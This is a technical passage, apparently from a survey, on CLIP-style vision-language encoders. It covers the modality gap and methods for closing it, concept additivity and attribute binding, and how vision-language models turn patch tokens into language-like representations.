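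*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (September 2026) tested this effect on ten image collections with CLIP's ViT-B/32. Small shifts towards a closed gap often helped. At the best setting for each collection, 3,487 predictions changed from wrong to right and 1,556 from right to wrong. Larger shifts reduced accuracy, which at α = 0.5 was on average 15.1 percentage points below the unshifted model's. Predictions became concentrated in a few classes, which the paper calls prediction-level hubness. At the least accurate settings, 33,804 predictions changed from right to wrong, and in the average collection five classes received 67 percent of them. With 100 classes, an even spread would give five classes about 5 percent.

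The formula predicted which classes would gain the extra predictions. Within each collection, the rank correlation between a class's bias and its increase in predictions averaged 0.80. Subtracting the calculated bias from the scores made predictions less concentrated in every collection and recovered part of the lost accuracy in most, which is good evidence that the bias helps cause both problems. The larger ViT-L/14 encoder also lost accuracy, by 10.5 points on average. The exception was EuroSAT with ViT-B/16, where a strong shift raised accuracy, as it did for Liang and colleagues with the same encoder.

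A gap of zero is not harmful in itself. Subtracting each group's mean from its embeddings also brings the groups together, and this changed accuracy by −4.2 to +4.1 points relative to the unshifted model, depending on the collection.

The same bias probably explains the drop in offensive labels. If widening the gap lowers the score of "thief" for every photograph and raises that of "gorilla", crime-related labels become rarer and non-human ones more common, which is what Liang and colleagues found. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the improvement depends on where those words lie in the embedding space and would not carry over to other labels.

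### Moving the texts without changing any answer

The class bias disappears if the texts move in a direction along which they do not differ from one another. Chowers and colleagues compute the principal components of the text embeddings, which are the directions in which the texts vary, and collect them as the columns of a matrix *V*. They then remove these directions from the gap vector:

$$\Delta'=\Delta-VV^{\top}\Delta.$$

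Moving all the texts by αΔ′ towards the images changes their dot products with a given image x by the same amount, $\alpha\,x\cdot\Delta'$. The texts' lengths also remain equal to one another, because every text has the same dot product with Δ′. The shift therefore preserves the order of the texts by distance or cosine similarity, and every zero-shot prediction. Any accuracy that the full shift gains or loses comes from the part of the gap vector that this method discards.

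With ten classes, the texts vary in at most nine of 512 dimensions, and much of the gap vector can lie outside those nine. ImageNet's 1,000 class names can vary in all 512, which would leave no direction to move in without risking changed answers. For such cases, Chowers and colleagues also use directions in which the texts vary only slightly, which changes a few answers.

If the answers stay the same, the benefit has to come from somewhere else. Chowers and colleagues prove that a smaller gap makes the answers less sensitive to noise in the text embeddings. Take two captions $y_1$ and $y_2$ with mean $\mu_y$. An image *x* is closer to the first if

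$$(x-\mu_y)\cdot(y_1-y_2)>0.$$

Moving the captions towards the image at right angles to $y_1-y_2$ leaves this product unchanged. Adding random noise to the captions, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and without moving their mean, changes the product by an amount whose variance is proportional to $\sigma^2\|x-\mu_y\|^2$. The farther the image is from the captions, the more a small tilt of the boundary between the captions changes the product.

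For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, the squared distance from an image to the mean caption averages about 1.20, of which the gap contributes 0.67. Removing the whole gap would leave 0.53 and reduce the typical disturbance by about a third. The reduction is smaller if only part of the gap vector is perpendicular to the differences among the texts.

In experiments with several models, predictions changed less often under random noise as the gap closed, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Predictions also changed less often when Chowers and colleagues quantized the embeddings, which means rounding each coordinate to one of a limited number of levels to save storage. Their levels covered the range from −3 to 3, so even 256 levels would lie 0.024 apart, while a typical coordinate of a unit vector in 512 dimensions is only about 0.04. A system that fits the levels to its data would have less rounding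 noise, so closing the gap would help less.

The theorem does not cover the noise from rewording texts, which moves all the embeddings in related ways and mostly along directions in which texts differ. Closing the gap still raised accuracy in a test with reworded answers to questions about images, but that test also replaced the wrong answers with random ones, so it did not measure the effect of rewording alone.

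### Comparing images with images during training

The contrastive loss tolerates a gap because it compares images only with texts. Mager and colleagues removed this restriction with a loss called xNCE. In each batch, they swap the members of a share of the pairs, so that the text joins the list of images and the image joins the list of texts, and then compute the usual loss. The loss still compares each swapped image with its matching text, because both have moved, but each unswapped image now competes against images as well as texts. In a batch of 576 pairs with a share of 1 percent, they swap five pairs, and each remaining image competes against five other images and 570 captions.

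The toy case from the previous section shows why so few comparisons can matter. The term *h*², which cancelled out when an image was compared only with texts, raises the similarity between two images, so the margin of the matching caption over another image is

$$r^2(1-u_i\cdot u_j)-2h^2.$$

For a gap of 0.82 and a cosine of 0.5 between the content vectors, the matching caption scores 0.080 higher than the other image and 0.416 higher than a mismatched caption. If the cosine is 0.8, the other image scores higher than the matching caption, and the loss is about 17 at a temperature of 0.01. Shrinking the gap now reduces the loss.

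Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on COCO with different losses. In the table, retrieval is the percentage of images for which the model ranks the right caption first. The objects column shows a score from 0 to 100 for how well a linear classifier identifies COCO's 80 object categories from the image embeddings. The last column is zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Training | Gap | Retrieval | Objects | ImageNet |
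|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.8 | 18.2 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7 | 70.5 | 15.5 |
| Extra alignment and uniformity terms | 0.12 | 76.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 |
| xNCE, 1 percent swapped | 0.12 | 75.8 | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| xNCE, 5 percent swapped | 0.08 | 75.7 | 23.3 | 50.7 |
| xNCE, 50 percent swapped | 0.05 | 75.2 | 28.9 | 46.3 |

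The models in the third and fourth rows both have a gap of 0.12, but their ImageNet accuracy differs by more than ten points. The length of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model classifies images, and how training closes the gap matters more.

A high temperature closes the gap most completely but also does the most harm. At a temperature of 0.70, the loss no longer concentrates on the most similar mismatched pairs, so training does little to teach the model fine distinctions. Its accuracy on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 fell only from 84.7 to 80.2 percent, while its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes collapsed. The same model was best at identifying COCO's broad object categories.

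The gain of 2.1 points on ImageNet with 1 percent swapped is larger than the variation between runs, but the comparison model had already lost accuracy in fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues measured 63.3 percent for an OpenAI CLIP model without fine-tuning. xNCE's advantage may partly come from preserving more of what CLIP had already learned. Mager and colleagues also used a starting temperature of 0.02 for xNCE, chosen after trying several values, but 0.01 for the ordinary loss. Nobody has yet reported training a large model with xNCE from scratch. In Mager and colleagues' small models of handwritten digits, xNCE reduced the gap from 0.75 to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01, but digit recognition fell from 92.2 to 88.1 percent.

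### Shared encoders and comparisons between models

Eslami and de Melo (2025), in *Mitigate the Gap*, change the architecture as well as the loss. Their model, AlignCLIP, passes images and texts through one transformer and one final projection. This prevents the drift that can occur between two separate encoders even when they start with identical weights, although images and texts still enter the shared encoder in different forms. The paper also adds a loss term that, like xNCE, pushes embeddings of the same modality away from each other. Unlike xNCE, it does this in a separate term, so another image does not compete directly with the matching caption.

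*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* also examined AlignCLIP and CLIPRefine, which further trains a finished CLIP model. Both methods reduced the gap while maintaining or improving average accuracy. CLIPRefine did so without the pile-up of predictions that a large shift causes. There is less evidence on AlignCLIP because its only public version uses a different encoder and allows few comparisons.

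Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 pretrained models and found a mild tendency for those with a larger gap to perform better. This does not mean that the gap helps, because the models also differ in size, embedding dimension and training data. They found that model size and embedding dimension had a stronger effect on performance than the gap. Embedding dimension can affect both the gap and performance. In the experiment by Fahim and colleagues, the gap grew with the number of dimensions. If more dimensions also improve accuracy, models with larger gaps will tend to be more accurate even if the gap contributes nothing. Experiments that start from one model and change only its training, like those of Mager and colleagues, are less open to this error.

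### Grouping images and texts by meaning

Zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval can both work well across a gap because they rank texts against one another for a given image, but grouping a mixed collection of images and texts by subject depends on the actual distances between items.

If a constant vector Δ separates images of dogs from their captions, the centre of the dog group lies halfway between the two, and the gap adds ‖Δ‖²/4 to the average squared distance from that centre, or 0.17 for CLIP. K-means clustering minimises this average distance across groups. When the gap is longer than the distance between the dog and soup centres, splitting images from texts reduces the average more than splitting dogs from soup.

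In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) tested this with V-Measure, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when each cluster contains one class and each class stays in one cluster. They moved a trained model's video embeddings and caption embeddings closer together as groups. V-Measure rose by 17.5 points, while retrieval hardly changed. Because the encoders stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the gap itself hampers clustering.

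They also trained models with two extra loss terms. One reduces the squared distance between matching embeddings, and the other spreads the midpoints of the pairs over the sphere. The table gives their COCO results, with retrieval and V-Measure scored from 0 to 100.

| Training | Gap | Similarity of matched pairs | Retrieval | V-Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.47 | 0.34 | 74.6 | 13.0 |
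| Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 0.63 | 73.2 | 13.0 |
| Two extra loss terms | 0.03 | 0.77 | 70.3 | 23.6 |

Grassucci and colleagues conclude that closing the gap improves clustering without harming retrieval. The COCO results support this only in part. Reducing the gap from 0.47 to 0.12 with a fixed temperature did not improve V-Measure, a clustering score, so much of the later improvement may come from the extra terms rather than the further 0.09 reduction in the gap. Retrieval also fell by 4.3 points.

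Their claim that all pairs have practically the same gap is also doubtful. They base it on the distance between image and text being nearly the same for every pair, but vectors of equal length can point in different directions. In the model with a learned temperature, a similarity of 0.34 means an average squared distance of 1.32, and a gap vector of length 0.47 accounts for only 0.22 of that. Subtracting the gap vector would leave most of the distance, whereas the extra loss terms reduced the squared distance to 0.46.

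### Mixed searches and captioners trained on text

A gap also hampers searches of collections that mix images and text, as CLIP's average similarities suggested. In COCO examples from Grassucci and colleagues, the model with a gap of 0.47 returned only texts as the nearest neighbours of a text query and only images as those of an image query. The model with almost no gap returned both kinds. Grassucci and colleagues showed individual searches and did not measure how often the best result came first.

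For OpenAI's CLIP, subtracting the gap vector might be enough to mix images and captions in search results. Before rescaling, it would roughly halve the average squared distance between an image and its caption, to about 0.66. That is less than the 0.98 between two unrelated captions, so in a search with a caption, the matching photograph would on average rank above unrelated captions. Captions that describe nearly the same scene as the query could still rank above the photograph.

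Another use is to train an image captioner without images. A language model learns to turn a caption's embedding back into the caption, then receives an image's embedding instead. The gap is an obstacle because the language model was never trained on vectors from the region where the image embeddings lie. Chowers and colleagues cite Zhang, Sui and Yeung (2024), who found in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* that a large gap limits this kind of transfer. Removing the gap vector moves the image embeddings into the captions' region but leaves the differences that vary from pair to pair, so the language model must also handle inputs some distance from any caption embedding it was trained on.

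A captioner trained on real image-caption pairs can learn to compensate for a constant offset, so it should gain less from a smaller gap. Grassucci and colleagues tested such a captioner on COCO. Its score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, rose from 153.2 to 160.9 with the two extra loss terms, but only to 155.0 with the fixed temperature, which had already removed most of the gap.

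## How the vectors represent objects, attributes and their combinations

A CLIP-style model gives every image and every caption one vector, however much the image or caption contains. The vector for "a red cube and a blue sphere" has to represent two shapes, two colours and which colour belongs to which shape.

### Concepts that add up

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested whether CLIP's text embeddings are roughly sums of one vector per concept. Their simplest example combines the colours blue, red and green with the objects bike and house, which gives six phrases. Let $\bar y$ be the mean of the six embeddings. The vector for "green", $v_{\text{green}}$, is the mean of the two phrases that contain the word, minus $\bar y$. The vector for "house" is the mean of the three house phrases, minus $\bar y$. Adding these vectors to the overall mean gives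 an approximation for "a green house":

$$\bar y+v_{\text{green}}+v_{\text{house}}=\tfrac23\,y_{\text{green house}}+\tfrac13\,y_{\text{green bike}}+\tfrac16\,(y_{\text{red house}}+y_{\text{blue house}})-\tfrac16\,(y_{\text{red bike}}+y_{\text{blue bike}}).$$

The approximation is exact if changing "green" to "red" moves the embedding by the same vector for a bike as for a house. "Green house" is a hard case because it can also mean a glasshouse. Trager and colleagues averaged the embeddings of phrases combining five colours and four objects in this way. When they passed the sum for "green house" to an image generator, it produced green-coloured houses.

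MIT-States is a collection of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. With a separate text embedding for each of the 28,175 possible pairs, CLIP identified the right pair for 7.7 percent of the images. Accuracy rose to 11.5 percent when each pair was represented by the sum of an attribute vector and an object vector, which required only 360 vectors in total. On UT Zappos, a collection of shoes, switching to sums lowered accuracy from 12.4 to 10.8 percent. Sums therefore keep most of the information CLIP uses for this task, though its accuracy is low either way.

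Additivity is weaker for images with several objects. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured how well sums of concept vectors explain the embeddings of two-object scenes. The sums explained 83 percent of the variation among CLIP's text embeddings and 30 percent among its image embeddings. The image figure rose to 71 percent when the vectors could also depend on an object's position. Untrained networks reached 56 percent for text and 34 percent for images with position included, so part of the additivity comes from the networks' design.

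When similarities are optimal for the contrastive loss, as derived earlier, a scaled similarity is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so adding vectors multiplies these ratios. This helps explain when a sum of concept vectors should represent their combination. Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image embeddings span the shared space, the text embeddings are exactly additive only when the concepts are independent given any image. Independence is plausible for a photograph of one green house, where the colour and the object can be judged separately, but it fails for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. Both colours and both shapes fit that picture, and so does "a red cube", but "a red sphere" does not.

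### Object bias

Two photographs of cars usually have more similar embeddings than two photographs of red things. Schrodi and colleagues call this object bias and measure it with the Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD):

$$\text{MOAD}=\frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}(s_o^+-s_o^-)-\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}(s_a^+-s_a^-).$$

*O* is the set of objects and *A* the set of attributes. For the object "car", $s_o^+$ is the average cosine similarity between images that both show a car, and $s_o^-$ is the average between images with a car and images without one. The terms for attributes are defined the same way. If sharing an object raises the average similarity from 0.45 to 0.60 and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.48 to 0.50, MOAD is half of 0.15 − 0.02, or 0.065. A positive value means a bias towards objects, and a negative value means a bias towards attributes. The same formula applies to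 texts.

Most of the 98 pretrained models that Schrodi and colleagues compared had a positive MOAD. In LAION-2B, the attribute words they counted were more frequent than the object words, so word frequency does not explain this object bias. The bias is another result of information imbalance, because it depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is visible. Suppose black is visible in 80 percent of images and 5 percent of their captions mention it, while dogs are visible in 2 percent of images and 90 percent of their captions mention them. Then "black" appears in 4 percent of all captions and "dog" in only 1.8 percent. But representing the dog helps an image encoder match 90 percent of the captions of dog photographs, while representing black helps with only 5 percent of the captions of images that contain it. Because every embedding has length one, a large component for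 black would also limit the size of the component for the dog.

Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training five models on their images of handwritten digits. Each model's captions always named one chosen property, such as colour or thickness, and one other property picked at random. Each model became biased towards the property that its captions always named. The bias was stronger in the image encoder, whose output has to match the caption even though the image doesn't indicate which properties the caption will mention.

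A lower object bias does not by itself make a model better at recognising attributes. Across the pretrained models, MOAD had no clear relation to attribute accuracy, though models that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes. One reason may be that MOAD is a difference, so it falls when images of the same object become less alike, even if the model does not represent attributes any better.

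### The red cube and the blue sphere

Binding means matching each attribute with its object. A model that only adds up concepts cannot do it, because "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same concepts and would get the same vector.

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often behaves like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. When they tested images with their original captions and reordered versions, CLIP often failed to score the original highest. Their benchmark, ARO, includes photographs with two captions that differ only in which object has which attribute. CLIP chooses the correct caption for 63 percent of these photographs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

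A model may score badly on this test because its embeddings don't record the pairing, or because they record it in a form that the comparison between image and text misses. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, distinguished between these causes by training separate linear classifiers on the image embeddings and the text embeddings. Each classifier had to predict the attribute of one object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. The test scenes contained combinations absent from the training scenes.

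They used three sets of computer-generated images. CLEVR shows simple coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR shows animals whose attributes depend on whether they stand on the left or right. PUG:SPARE, which the team made, removes that link with position. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Guessing would get the attribute right 12 percent of the time, or 25 percent on PUG:SPAR, and the caption right 50 percent of the time.

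| Images | Attribute from image embedding | Attribute from text embedding | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, with linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

A classifier can therefore recover the pairing almost perfectly from either embedding alone, but comparing the two embeddings gives results close to chance. The classifiers' scores need some caution, because a classifier can find traces of a pairing that the encoder never had to learn. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to identify which attributes were present, classifiers still reached 66 percent on images and 85 percent on text. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, but its image scores fall from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent with many.

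A simplified example shows how the dot product can lose the pairing of colors and shapes. Suppose the image embedding moves by $+\beta e_1$ for a red cube with a blue sphere and by $-\beta e_1$ for a blue cube with a red sphere, while the text embedding moves by $+\beta e_2$ or $-\beta e_2$ for the corresponding captions. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular to each other and to everything else in the embeddings, these movements add nothing to the dot product, and both captions get the same score. Applying a matrix that turns $e_2$ into $e_1$ to the text embedding would add $\beta^2$ to the right caption's score and subtract $\beta^2$ from the wrong one's.

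Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a matrix, *A*, and replaced the usual dot product with $x\cdot Ay$. They trained *A* on true captions and copies with the pairings swapped, and left both encoders unchanged. The last column of the table shows the result. The matrix also made the image and text classifiers much more alike. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between their weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

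The gain is smaller on real photographs. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's swapped attributes from 63 to 69 percent. Accuracy rose from 63 to 82 percent on ARO's relations, where a wrong caption might be "the grass eats the horse", and from 62 to 74 percent on the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a benchmark designed so that the wrong captions also read naturally. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with both encoders fine-tuned on similar wrong captions, reached 71, 81 and 75 percent on the same three tests. A linear map can thus work about as well as this fine-tuning, but both get more than a quarter of the attribute questions wrong. The map also slightly lowered accuracy on images of single objects.

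### Pairings that CLIP has to learn one by one

Uselis and colleagues found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each whole object, such as a red cube. Subtracting the vector for a red cube from a scene's embedding and adding the vector for a green cube gives nearly the embedding of the changed scene. For CLEVR images, a search with the edited embedding returned the intended scene almost every time. A linear classifier can recover which color belongs to which shape because the vector for a red cube is more than the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube".

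The extra part follows no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted image embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, but the objects could be identified less than 20 percent of the time. CLIP seems to store a separate adjustment for each combination. If two encoders each learn such adjustments, there is little reason to expect the adjustments to match for combinations that were rare in training. The results with the linear map may therefore not hold for new combinations, which Koishigarina and colleagues did not design their test to measure.

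### When a larger text encoder lowers accuracy

A model can also get worse at ordinary zero-shot classification, which compares images with text, while its image embeddings remain as useful as before. Char and colleagues found an example of this in September 2026 with oversized text encoders. With an image encoder of 86 million parameters and 12 million training pairs, average zero-shot performance over 30 tasks was 38.2 percent with a text encoder of 37 million parameters, 37.7 percent with 63 million and about 37.0 percent with 145 million. Linear classifiers trained on the image features did not get worse as the text encoder grew.

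The overfitting behind this fall is visible in the loss. Larger text encoders lowered the loss on the training pairs, but beyond a certain size they raised it on images and captions from other collections. Increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, corrected the fall. Doubling it for the 145-million-parameter text encoder alone raised the average from about 37.0 to 39.3 percent, higher than any smaller text encoder had reached with the same image encoder. Doubling it for both encoders gave 38.5 percent, and doubling it for the image encoder alone lowered the average.

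The largest image encoder trained on 12 million pairs showed no such fall. The tasks were classification and retrieval, so the results do not show how the size of the text encoder affects binding.

### The limits of a single cosine similarity

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that training cannot solve these problems. They claim to prove that no arrangement of unit vectors lets cosine similarity capture both basic image content and any one of binding, spatial relations or negation.

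Their argument about binding has three steps. An image of two objects should be similar to images of each object and dissimilar to all others, so they place its vector along the sum of the two objects' vectors. They then assume that making a cube red shrinks its vector slightly and adds a multiple of the text vector for "red". Let *p* and *q* be the multiples for "red" and "blue", and δ the small amount of shrinkage. The image of a red cube and a blue sphere then lies along

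$$(1-\delta)\,(x_{\text{cube}}+x_{\text{sphere}})+p\,y_{\text{red}}+q\,y_{\text{blue}},$$

and so does the image of a blue cube and a red sphere.

The conclusion depends on the second step, which Kang and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. It leaves out any component that depends on the pairing of attribute and object. They report that the result holds under random noise, but a component that a model has learned for red cubes is not random. The first step is also stricter than their own conditions, which require only that some similarities be higher than others. With a finite number of concepts, the vectors for the two images can move slightly apart without violating any of these conditions.

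They conclude that "not a cube" must be the exact opposite of "a cube", but vectors for single objects can meet all three of their conditions on negation without this. Exact opposites would violate the condition that "not a cube" and "not a sphere" be more similar than "a cube" and "a sphere", because the two similarities would be equal. Instead, each object *x* can have its own direction $e_x$ for both image and text, perpendicular to all the others, and "not *x*" can have the vector $-0.6\,e_x+0.8\,n$, where *n* is a direction shared by all negations and perpendicular to every $e_x$. "A cube" then has a similarity of −0.6 to "not a cube" and 0 to "not a sphere", while the two negations have a similarity of 0.64. Their argument about spatial relations also assumes a particular form for the vectors.

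*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) shows more generally that vectors in a space of *N* dimensions can be arranged to rank every scene's own caption first and every object present above every object absent, as long as scenes have at most *N*/2 objects. With CLIP's 512 dimensions, this covers scenes with up to 256 objects, although the difference in score between right and wrong matches may be very small.

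Uselis and colleagues show that training can find such an arrangement. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. With 125,000 possible objects, recognition of whole objects was below chance when training covered 30 percent of them and almost perfect at 40 percent. In the successful models, concepts combine partly by multiplication. If ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, the two pairings differ by

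$$(v_{\text{red}}-v_{\text{blue}})\odot(v_{\text{cube}}-v_{\text{sphere}}),$$

which is not zero in general. The same vectors for "red" and "cube" then work in every combination, so both encoders can learn one rule. In the main experiments both encoders received lists of symbols, but scene encoders trained on pixels gave similar results. Neither reply tests binding, negation and spatial relations together, so whether one trained model can handle all three with a single cosine similarity remains open.

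Kang and colleagues' method keeps all the token vectors. It computes the cosine similarity of every word piece with every image patch, and a small network scores the resulting table. On a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25 percent, the method raised accuracy from 30.5 to 63.7 percent. NegCLIP reached only 33.2 percent there, so training on wrong captions is probably not the whole reason for the gain. On a test of negation, accuracy rose from 41.5 to 48.6 percent. On ARO's swapped attributes, the method reached 68.1 percent, about the same as the linear map, which keeps one vector per caption.

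If a suitable arrangement exists, something else must explain CLIP's failure, and Lo points to the loss. In a version of the loss with one wrong caption per image, π is the probability that this caption is the true one with its attributes swapped. If we ignore accidental swaps and a term that is tiny when other wrong captions are easy to reject, the loss of a model that binds perfectly is at most π log 2 lower than that of a bag-of-words model. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap, this maximum difference is about 0.00007. The figure does not carry over directly to CLIP, which compares each image with thousands of wrong captions at once, but swaps are still rare in its training data. Lo's explanation is consistent with the improvement from fine-tuning on swapped captions.

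Lo also measured how far apart text encoders place two captions with swapped colours. The average distance ranged from 0.195 to 0.321 across 18 models. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32 it was 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.97. At that distance, an image's cosine similarity to the right caption could exceed its similarity to the wrong one by up to 0.237, far more than CLIP needs at a temperature of 0.01. The text encoder therefore separates the captions, but the image embedding does not point along the difference between them, as the linear map's success also suggests.

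A stricter limit may apply to nested descriptions. Lo analysed a scheme that multiplies each part by a vector for its role, adds the parts and rescales the sum at every level of nesting. With two parts per level, swapping two parts at depth *D* changes the cosine similarity by $2\cdot2^{-D}$, which is 0.5 at depth two and 0.25 at depth three. In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions, the threshold for detecting a difference was about 0.44, so only two levels could be told apart. The proof for finite dimensions is missing a step, and the limit applies only to encoders that build their vectors this way.

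## What vision-language models inherit from these encoders

When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer about an image, the error may come from the image encoder, the language model, or the adapter that connects them. Researchers tell these apart by testing the encoder's features directly and comparing the results with the model's answers.

### From patch tokens to an answer

Most open vision-language models follow the design of LLaVA (2023), which joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a small trained adapter. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) still describes this design as popular. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues built an especially simple version from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder and Google's Gemma 2 language model, with about 2 billion parameters.

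For each image, the encoder outputs 256 patch tokens and a class token, which the model discards. A linear adapter multiplies each patch token $v_i$ by a learned matrix *W* and adds a learned offset *b*:

$$p_i=Wv_i+b.$$

The result is a visual token, a vector of the same length as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model receives the 256 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the user's question. Its attention heads then carry information from the visual tokens to the positions where it generates the answer.

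Venhoff and colleagues trained only the adapter, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions about images. The model answered 39.6 percent of questions correctly on GQA, a test about the content of photographs. LLaVA-1.5, whose larger language model was also trained on images, reached 62.0 percent. A linear map is therefore enough to connect the two networks, though further training helps.

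The language model does not inherit the modality gap directly, because it never receives the image's embedding in the shared space. Even if every patch token contained the same offset *c*, the adapter could cancel it by changing *b* to *b* − *Wc*. The binding failures described earlier need not carry over either, because they arise when a single image vector is compared with a single caption vector, whereas the language model can combine tokens from 256 places in the image.

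Many vision-language models take their patch tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer because the class token draws on that layer's output to form the image's embedding. The last layer's output at the patch positions has no effect on the embedding, so the contrastive loss does not shape it directly.

Contrastively trained encoders remain common in open models. Gemma 3 (2025) uses a SigLIP encoder, and Qwen3-VL (2025) uses a SigLIP 2 encoder with further training. Other models, such as EVEv2 (2025), have no separate encoder and pass image patches to the language model through a thin input layer. Developers of closed models often do not disclose what they use, so the most direct tests of inheritance involve open models.

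### How visual tokens come to resemble language

In an early study, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the adapter already turns patches into words. Their encoder, BEIT, was trained on images without captions, and their language model, GPT-J, on text alone. They found the five GPT-J vocabulary entries nearest to each visual token and used CLIP to score how well these words matched the image. The words scored 19.17, no better than words near random vectors (19.22), while nouns from human captions scored 27.89.

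The translation into words happened inside GPT-J, partly in single MLP neurons. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to its token. Multiplying that vector by the matrix GPT-J uses to predict the next word shows which words the neuron makes more probable. One neuron that responded to horses in images made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more probable. Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Switching off 6,400 high-scoring neurons lowered the probability of the noun in the model's caption by 80 percent on average, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

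Venhoff and colleagues measured the change layer by layer. Because they had left Gemma 2 unchanged, they could use sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained on its internal activations for text. Let $V_i^l$ be the state of visual token *i* after layer *l*, and $\text{SAE}_l$ the autoencoder for that layer. The average error in rebuilding *N* visual tokens is

$$E_l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|V_i^l-\text{SAE}_l(V_i^l)\right\|^2.$$

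The autoencoder's error is low when visual tokens resemble the text it was trained on. Both the error and the number of active features fell and levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether the description of any of the three strongest features matched something in the image. Matches became common at about the same depth. They concluded that the encoder's output fits poorly with the early layers of the language model.

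Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, found meaningful matches much earlier. They passed about 3 million captions through each language model and stored the vectors of the words in context from eight layers. For each visual token, they then searched the stored vectors from all eight layers for the most similar ones. A patch showing part of a tower might match "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged a token interpretable if at least one of its five nearest words fitted the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image.

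Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, 68 percent of visual tokens were interpretable by this method. When Krojer and colleagues instead compared the tokens with the model's input vectors for vocabulary entries, 32 percent were interpretable, and 24 percent were with the output vectors used to predict words. Even before the first layer, visual tokens tended to be most similar to text vectors from the middle layers. In a model that combined SigLIP with the language model OLMo, the text vectors nearest to these input tokens came mostly from layer 8. In one that combined SigLIP with Qwen2, the nearest text vectors came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens came from.

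This mismatch in depth could explain the earlier results. The autoencoder for layer 2 learned only from text at layer 2, so it would reconstruct a visual token poorly if that token already resembled text at layer 16. The error would fall at later layers, where the text has been processed further. Likewise, a visual token's nearest vocabulary entries can look random if the token resembles a word in context rather than a word on its own. However, the studies used different language models, and Krojer and colleagues did not test BEIT.

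Their measure is also generous, because a token counts as interpretable if just one word out of five fits. In two larger ready-made models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, only 33 to 35 percent of tokens were interpretable. Krojer and colleagues did not test how these resemblances affect the models' answers. A visual token can have meaningful nearest neighbours among texts even if its similarity to all of them is low, so the results do not mean that visual and text tokens mix. As described earlier, image and caption vectors inside vision-language models had an average similarity of only 0.020.

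Nine of the 15 models came from a controlled experiment that paired three encoders with three language models and trained only an adapter. Tokens from DINOv2, which learned without captions, were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. Yet captions generated from DINOv2's features averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.8 for the other two encoders. An encoder's features can roughly resemble language without training on captions, but such training seems to help a language model write better descriptions from them.

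The difference is especially clear for pictures of text. In one example with CLIP's encoder, the nearest text vectors were the exact words in the image, while DINOv2's tokens matched generic words such as "screenshot". This suggests that a vision-language model can inherit some of its reading ability from captions that copy visible words, but Krojer and colleagues showed examples and did not measure how often such matches occur.

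When a language model forms its representation of a pictured object in late layers, it can be less able to recall facts about that object. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report that many vision-language models recall facts less well from images than their original language models do from text. They attribute this to the order of two steps. To say when a pictured building opened, the model must first identify the building and then retrieve the fact. If it identifies the building only in later layers, the computation has already passed through the earlier layers that retrieve facts.

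### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

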